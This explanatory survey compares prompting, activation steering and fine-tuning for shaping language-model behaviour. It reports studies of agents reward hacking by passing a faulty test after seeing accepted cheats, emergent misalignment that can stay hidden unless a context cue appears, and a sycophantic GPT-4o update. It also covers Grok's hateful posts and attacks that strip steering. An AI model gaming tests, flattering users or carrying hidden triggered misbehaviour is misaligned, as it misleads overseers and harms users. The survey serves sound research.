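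Luo and colleagues also found that adding the usual KL penalty to GRPO made new tasks harder to learn without reliably protecting old ones. The penalty limits how much the model's answers change on the current task's prompts, but forgetting depends on how much they change on earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues say *RL's Razor* credits the KL penalty with reducing forgetting, but that paper's experiments didn't use one. CPO instead discourages further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

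A smaller study gives some reason to doubt that KL divergence is the right measure. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more old skills than a supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence from the original. It also kept 68 percent of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52 percent for the supervised model. But the study measured the divergence on the old tasks rather than the new one, and it started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so it is a weak test of the claim by Shenfeld and colleagues.

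### Loss of variety

A model can stay close to its original and still lose most of its less common answers. The theorem in *RL's Razor* treats training as repeated rounds of filtering the model's answers and refitting it to the ones that pass. Ordinary gradient steps preserve the proportions among correct answers less well than this process does, because they favor correct answers that the model already gives often. In the algebra example, with one adjustable score per answer, algebra's share of the correct answers rises from 75 to about 96 percent by the time 99 percent of all answers are right. Diagrams have almost disappeared by then, even though the KL divergence is only about 1.02 nats.

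Preference fine-tuning can narrow the output even when optimization is perfect. Suppose people prefer one of two equally common replies 62 percent of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 0.5. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the perfectly optimized model gives the preferred reply about 148 times as often as the other, so a mild preference nearly eliminates one of the replies.

Most recent measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, rather than from preference fine-tuning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. Training reduced the average number of different openings among the 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2, and the trained model usually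 began "Alright, I have this problem".

Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, recovers only part of the variety. Doubling the temperature in the algebra example raises diagrams from 4 to 17 percent of the correct answers, still below the original 25, and raises errors from 1 to 8 percent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. With many attempts per problem, it solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty during training left single-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered the success rate over 128 attempts.

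(A prompt that asks for a diagram might work better than a higher temperature, since it could favor one approach without making errors more likely. Neither study tested this.)

Using the base model for most of the text recovers more of its capabilities. Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time, and sampled the rest from the base model. With one attempt per problem, this combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. However, it requires running both models at every step.

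### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

If a base model can already solve a problem once in a hundred tries, reinforcement learning may only make the solution more frequent. To separate this from new ability, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent. After training, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 11 to 40 percent. With 128 attempts, though, the chance of solving each problem at least once averages about 96 percent for the base model and 50 percent for the trained model.

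Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a math and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have produced them itself.

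Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of grade-school math questions, and 24 of the problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning. They also found that distillation, meaning supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, raised success at every number of attempts they tested. So although supervised fine-tuning may make a model forget more, it can also teach the model methods it would otherwise rarely or never try.

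If training mostly makes good answers more frequent, better sampling might do the same without it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample answers in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for a whole answer. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the answer's own log-probability, with a KL penalty of $1/(\alpha-1)$. Their sampler repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the more probable version. Karan and Du report single-attempt results that match, and sometimes beat, those of reinforcement learning.

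Zhang and colleagues tested this method with $\alpha=4$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points but left them about 10 points behind the trained models. On the harder AIME problems, it did not consistently improve accuracy. More answers became repetitive or ended without a result, so the token limit may have lowered the method's scores.

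In the token-swapping experiment, the base model solved 10.0 percent of the AIME problems with one attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3 percent. A combination that used the trained model's choice of token where the two disagreed solved 18.4 percent, but using the base model's first choice at those points solved only 14.7 percent. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from a small number of decisions that the base model would usually make differently.

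Longer training is the main reply to Yue and colleagues. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models could not, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or all of them, and measured success over 128 attempts on three math benchmarks (in percent):

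| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, but the gains over the base model are about a point or less and could be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this training for four times as long, overall success over many attempts fell, but it rose steadily on problems the base model had never solved. They conclude that the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones. A base model has little to forget on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, which could explain why longer training helped in ProRL.

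*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that some problems became solvable during training even though the base model had failed them in every sampled attempt. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

Whether a model has "never solved" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 0.3 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 46 percent of the time. So the dispute is partly about how rare success must be before making it common counts as adding an ability.

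As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that training on a typical mixture of problems mostly makes the model favor solutions it could already produce, with some loss of variety, while training on problems it usually fails can help it solve ones it couldn't before. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first claim. It found that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use, so they don't establish a limit on what larger training runs can add.

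### What a condition costs while it is active

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base language model, found that longer worked examples in the prompt generally improved scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, though, examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so the developers left them out.

Activation steering can harm a model's other capabilities more because it usually acts on every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether a brief intervention would work. Their method, prefix steering, adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. The effect can last because later tokens depend on the altered activations and on the words already written. For example, one model steered at a single token began its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further intervention.

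Zhu and Zhu steered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters toward safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for a final answer. They measured side effects with MATH-500 for the formatting tasks and with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for the others. Steering at one or five tokens kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and generally preserved more accuracy. Raising the strength of continuous steering made replies only slightly safer and reduced accuracy a lot.

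Neither prompting nor prefix steering was better in every case. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on writing the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting was weaker on plain text because the models tend to box their answers by default, and an instruction has to override that tendency.

These tests probably understate how much steering can reduce the model's other capabilities, because Zhu and Zhu only considered settings that kept at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's score on a small set of tuning questions. A developer who needs stronger control might have to accept a larger reduction.

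Another way to limit the damage is to penalize steering for its effect on the output. Two vectors of the same length can change the next token's probabilities by very different amounts. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, therefore use a penalty that approximates the KL divergence from the unsteered model:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(\delta)$$

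Here $\delta$ is the change that steering makes to each token's raw score, and the variance weights each token by its original probability. Raising every score equally gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings, and its replies were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-N sampling. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and the method has to generate many replies to find the right vectors for each prompt.

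Prompts also take up context space and computing time. If a model can handle 8,192 tokens, twenty examples of 150 tokens each leave 5,192 for the question and answer. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied used an average of 6,504 tokens per AIME answer, so many of its answers would no longer fit. A program can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the results, but the prompt still occupies the context, and the model still has to attend to it for each new token. Fine-tuning the behavior into the weights avoids both problems.

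## Which method holds up when the context pushes the other way?

Fine-tuned behavior usually holds up better than prompted behavior when the model is told to drop it, but text in the context can override either. A prompt is part of the context, so later text can contradict or outweigh it. Fine-tuning changes the model's default behavior, which the context then has to overcome.

In the Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues, the odds of a behavior are its starting odds multiplied by the evidence in the context. Suppose a model's odds of being sarcastic are normally 1 to 100, and a system prompt multiplies them by 1,000. The odds are then 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. Suppose each neutral reply in the conversation then divides the odds by three, because a sarcastic assistant is less likely to write one. After two such replies the probability of sarcasm is 53 percent, and after four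 it is 11 percent.

A model fine-tuned to the same odds of 10 to 1, with no prompt, would lose its sarcasm just as quickly. But an instruction to ignore the system prompt could return the prompted model to 1 percent, while the fine-tuned model has no system prompt to ignore. Training can also raise the starting odds much further. At 1,000 to 1, the model would still be sarcastic about 93 percent of the time after four neutral replies. (Bigelow and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so this applies their arithmetic to a case they left out.)

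### Long conversations

Prompted behavior can fade even when nobody argues against it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B, a small language model, gave to the system prompt. That share stayed almost constant within each turn but fell significantly from one turn to the next. The model also followed its instructions less as the same conversations went on, though this does not prove that the falling attention was the cause.

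Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical scale, without seeing the persona prompt.

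Repeating the whole persona prompt during the conversation reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. Waiting for drift to appear before stepping in worked no better than a fixed schedule. No method eliminated drift, but the best one reduced it by 87 percent by using another model to compare the student's latest ratings with the first ones and write a specific correction. That model received scores on the same 18 items used to measure success, so the method may do less for parts of the persona that the scale does not cover.

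A trained default can drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined models with no system prompt in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. It measured how closely the models' internal activations resembled those of the usual assistant persona. The models stayed near that persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the subject was emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

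### Training a persona into the weights

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as the humorous assistant's statement that it is not afraid to tease gently.

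Training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the persona's statements in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without those statements. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own, with an added KL penalty for stability.

In the second stage, the partly trained model wrote more training data about its own character: 10,000 reflections, such as letters to its earlier self and encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts was meant to teach it details of the character that the original statements left out.

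Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona would survive an instruction to drop it. To each of 500 prompts, they added one of eight such instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. If its predictions were no longer accurate, the persona had probably disappeared.

System-prompt personas were the most brittle, and the models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the three models, and DPO followed by the second stage did better than DPO alone.

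Another test put neutral text in the conversation, like the neutral replies in the sarcasm example. The original model answered a question as usual, and the fine-tuned model then responded to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed personas and false identifications.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
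| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then self-generated reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Models trained with DPO alone returned to the style of the earlier reply more often than models that also went through the second stage. This test did not include prompted or steered models, so it shows only that the second stage made the trained personas more stable.

There is also evidence that training changed the models' default behavior. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge infer its choice. The three models' resulting rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona.

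These results favor Maiya and colleagues' own method, and some of their choices may have helped it. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers for training and also judged which replies were more coherent. It preferred the fine-tuned models' replies to prompted ones 89 percent of the time for Llama, 93 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Gemma, and to steered ones 78, 94 and 82 percent of the time. A judge may favor writing that resembles its own, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate other models could introduce bias.

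The eight instructions also do not all test the same thing. One asks the model to respond only in a way that "feels most like you," and if training has changed the default, staying in character is arguably the right response. Another asks for a neutral tone, so a model that remains sarcastic is disobeying a reasonable request. The brittle system prompt would be better for a developer who wants users to be able to change the tone.

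*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models' accuracy depend less on the persona in the system prompt, but it also made them worse at staying in a persona when the task called for one, such as solving math problems as a kindergartener.

Even if a model keeps writing in a persona's style, its decisions may not have changed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with vectors made from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk. The vectors clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed their choices in two gambling games in none of 40. The study tested steering rather than fine-tuning, but the classifier that Maiya and colleagues used can't show whether decisions changed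 either, because it identifies a persona from its writing.

Maiya and colleagues report that the training does little harm to general capabilities. These are the scores, in percent, before and after training for the "flourishing" persona, which tells hard truths and puts humanity's interests first:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.9 → 42.9 | 54.7 → 47.9 | 43.9 → 44.5 |
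| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 72.6 → 71.5 | 59.5 → 70.2 | 61.2 → 62.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 60.8 → 59.2 | 59.2 → 60.4 | 50.1 → 56.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 59.2 → 56.0 | 59.0 → 61.3 | 59.0 → 57.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.4 → 64.1 | 74.1 → 74.2 | 60.6 → 59.5 |

Most changes are small, but Qwen lost almost 7 points on TruthfulQA, which is odd for a persona meant to be candid. The malicious persona lowered scores much more, to 53.9 on MMLU and 41.9 on ARC for Llama, probably because its training examples included deliberately wrong answers.

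### When teammates cheat

Context can also overcome a trained disposition without anyone telling the model to drop it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents working on programming problems in which one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

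When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, and the rule against cheating was still in their instructions.

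The rule was also part of the prompt, so the conflict was partly between two pieces of context. Training gave the agents a tendency to follow the rule, but that tendency was weak once the record suggested that nobody enforced it. One sentence could have a large effect even without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty and there was no such sentence.

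Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may show agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Both seem to matter. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the label made a difference. But 68 percent is still a high rate for copying something the record described as penalized. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

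A warning from an honest teammate worked well only if it came early enough. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent if the cheat was already marked as accepted.

Clearing the context removed most of the effect. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

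Nearly all of these figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models differed widely. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training can make a disposition hold under this kind of pressure. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

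Vaid's agents were not under attack, but people who deliberately write hostile prompts can also sometimes get fine-tuned models to act against their training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The persistence of fine-tuning is a disadvantage when training teaches something unintended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a kind of generalization called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, and that its accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped to 47.4 percent. Training on secure code had no such effect.

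Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect as training it on insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in a single area, and it became more broadly malicious even though it had no malicious examples to imitate.

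They attribute this to a persona the model had already learned. They used a sparse autoencoder to search 2.1 million internal features for those that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this view, bad advice is evidence about what kind of character is speaking, and training makes that character the default. Examples in a prompt can reveal an author in a similar way, but the change from training remains after the examples are gone.

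Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the starting model matters. Its activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere.

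Some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly while they played the same persona. A measure of how stable their answers were fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code, and by 60 percent after training on secure code. The changes were usually smaller after secure training, often a single point on the rating scale. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose may therefore also make its prompted personas less reliable.

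Whether more training can undo emergent misalignment depends on how one tests for it. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed it completely in their evaluation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples and found almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

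The difference was much larger when a single round of training mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

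In these cases, fine-tuning did not set one default for every situation. It taught the model to behave differently depending on cues in the context, much as a control code does, except that nobody chose the code or knew it was there. A test without the right cue would make the model look safe. (Adding a special prompt during training can reduce emergent misalignment, but similar prompts may later bring it back.)

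### Two failures in deployed chatbots

In 2025, one widely used chatbot failed after its developer changed its weights, and another failed after a change to its instructions. The companies' accounts show that these two kinds of error can develop very differently.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

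The update had passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The update set a new default for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The other failure involved Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI attributed this to a code update that accidentally restored old instructions, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

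xAI says that these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Other people's posts therefore became part of the problem, because the instructions told the model to follow their lead.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Weights | Instructions |
| How it reached users | A rollout over April 24 and 25 | A code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 |
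| When the company recognized the problem | By Sunday, April 27 | The morning of July 8 |
| First response | New system prompt late on Sunday | Chatbot disabled after 16 hours |
| Repair | Old version restored, starting Monday and taking about 24 hours | Old instructions removed |

The Grok error appeared and ended faster, but other factors besides the method affected the timing. Open praise for Hitler is much easier to notice than excessive flattery. OpenAI also chose to release and withdraw its update gradually to keep the service stable. Both companies could return to an earlier version, so neither had to retrain a model to repair the damage.

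OpenAI's response shows the difference in speed within a single incident. The company used a new system prompt to reduce the harm the same night, then spent about a day replacing the weights. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, made the same point about Grok, telling Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update. Mistakes in a prompt can take effect just as quickly. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt without authorization, and it began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours.

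Errors in instructions can also be easier to diagnose. xAI says it ran experiments on the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. OpenAI could give only an early assessment that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone.

But instructions may not fully explain what Grok did. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how training could contribute. They gave several versions of GPT-4.1 a system prompt with almost the same wording that xAI blamed. The original model and one trained on secure code did not become misaligned, but a version trained on insecure code, with a special prompt during training, gave many misaligned answers. The same instruction can therefore be harmless with one set of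 weights and harmful with another, though the experiment doesn't show how xAI trained Grok.

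## What happens when conditioning and fine-tuning are combined?

Developers combine the two methods in several ways, each of which loses some of the advantages of the methods it joins. They can train a model on labeled good and bad behavior and then condition on the good label, or train a model to act without a prompt as it would with one. They can also add a prompt during training and drop it afterwards, or take the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's predictions and add it to a larger model's predictions.

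### Training on labeled good and bad behavior

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. For one set of models, they scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it according to its score. These models learned to predict all of the text. Users then prompt the models with the good marker.

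The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on language benchmarks. Deleting the worst documents also made the output much less toxic. But on two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide, deletion moved the model further from GPT-3's predictions than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a loss of general capability.

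Labels worked better when they were introduced earlier in training. On the personal-information task, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models trained with labels only in a final fine-tuning stage scored 0.0018 when that stage was half of training and 0.0023 when it was a tenth. All of these runs used supervised training. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left out the results because they were not competitive, so the experiment doesn't show that labels beat well-tuned RLHF.

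An offensive sentence can still teach a model grammar and facts, and the marker lets the model learn these without making offensiveness part of its default behavior. Large models may benefit from poor data even without labels. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, not filtering the data worked best.

Examples of harmful content can also help a model handle harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with such requests after fine-tuning on harmless math problems. The rate was 38.8 percent for a model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8 percent for one pretrained only on the safest text. Adding examples of refusals, moral lessons and rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered the rate to 20.0 percent.

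Maini and colleagues then inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages in the pretraining data. During generation, their program compared possible continuations and discarded the half that the model was most likely to follow with the tag. This lowered the rate to about 8 percent. The rate was about 30 percent when they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning. But that model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text and refusals, so the timing of the tag may not explain the whole difference.

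Labels can improve a model's skills as well as its behavior. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on a five-step scale from low to high quality. They then pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labeling only the math and code in its training data. When prompted for high quality, the model averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. On grade-school math problems, it scored 50.2, compared with 35.8.

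In related runs that started from a partly trained model, the improvement mostly disappeared when the prompt had no label. The model seems to have learned from the labels to distinguish good work from bad, without its default output improving much. Cui and colleagues also tested the models trained without labels using the same labels in their prompts, so the wording alone does not explain the gains. In supervised fine-tuning, labels added only 0.8 to 1.7 points, probably because developers had already selected those data for quality, which left smaller differences for labels to mark.

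### Requesting several scores at once

A single label cannot represent a trade-off, such as accepting a less helpful answer in exchange for a safer one. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put several scores in each training prompt, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to produce the answer that had received those scores. A user then sets the trade-off by requesting different scores.

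The reward models compute each score from the answer itself, so asking for a high score avoids the problem of luck that arises when asking for a high return in a game. But few answers in the data score high on everything, so the model has few examples of how to meet such a request. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model answer 20,000 prompts with ambitious score requests, scored the answers, discarded those that fell below a threshold on every score, and trained the model again on the rest.

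With one such round, the method reached better combinations of scores than RLHF and took 103.6 GPU-hours, compared with 1,477.1 for RLHF. But the RLHF figure covers five separate models, one for each trade-off, or about 295 hours per model. A developer who needs only one fixed trade-off would save roughly two thirds of the time instead of over nine tenths.

Keeping a range of behavior available also helped with summarization. The original model's summaries were faithful to their sources but scored poorly on human preference. Supervised fine-tuning improved the preference scores but made the summaries less faithful, and RLHF starting from the fine-tuned model did not easily restore that faithfulness. The score-conditioned model could produce more faithful summaries on request.

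### The bad behavior is still available

A model trained with labels learns both the bad behavior and the label that produces it. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful scores, which they consider a problem for all conditional training. A developer can stop users from typing the label, but other text may have the same effect. When Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts to draw out bad behavior, their label-trained models produced much less of it than ordinary ones. Even so, bad output kept rising over ten rounds of attacks, with no clear sign of leveling off.

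Labeling mistakes also carry over into the model's answers. On the help site with three writers, suppose a labeler marks every careful answer good and every careless one bad, but also marks a fifth of the hostile ones good. One in six answers marked good then contains a planted bug, and so does one in six answers from a model that has learned the label perfectly.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, try to keep users' text from overriding the label. They start from the way an ordinary model predicts the next token when it must guess a feature $f$ of the writing, such as its source:

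$$P(\text{next token}\mid\text{context})=\sum_f P(f\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{next token}\mid f,\text{context})$$

Whoever writes the context controls the first factor in the sum. A few sentences in the style of a Reddit post can make the model write as if for Reddit. If the developer supplies $f$ directly, that factor drops out.

Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives 844 such features through a separate network. The part that writes text can read from this network but cannot change it. To test the design, an attacker tried to remove a requested concept from the reply by adding text to the user's instruction, revising that text up to eight times. Mancelle-3B kept 92 percent of its original concept score, compared with 26 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the concept was requested in a prompt.

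Pythia-2.8B is the fairer comparison because it is similar in size and Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same kind of steered conversations. It kept 85 percent, so this training may account for much of Mancelle-3B's advantage over Qwen. The gap between Mancelle-3B and Pythia widened against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated 2 of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 in Pythia. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse on general benchmarks, scoring 35.0 percent on MMLU against Pythia's 38.6. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating Mancelle-3B's training data nearly ten times.

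A separate channel protects the label from the conversation, but anyone who controls the channel can still request whatever the model has learned. The channel also fails against an attacker with deeper access. When Castillo and colleagues let an attack write directly into many of the model's layers, the attack removed most of the steering.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the prompt $c$ and a question $q$. The copy in training, the student, receives only the question. Training reduces

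$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,q)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The divergence reaches zero when the student's answers to $q$ follow the same distribution as the prompted teacher's. Fine-tuning therefore aims at exactly the distribution that conditioning produces, with no reward model. The divergence also runs in the direction that heavily penalizes the student for dropping answers the teacher would give, so it should preserve variety better than reinforcement learning. But the student inherits the prompt's failures. If the teacher obeys the prompt 80 percent of the time, so does a perfect student.

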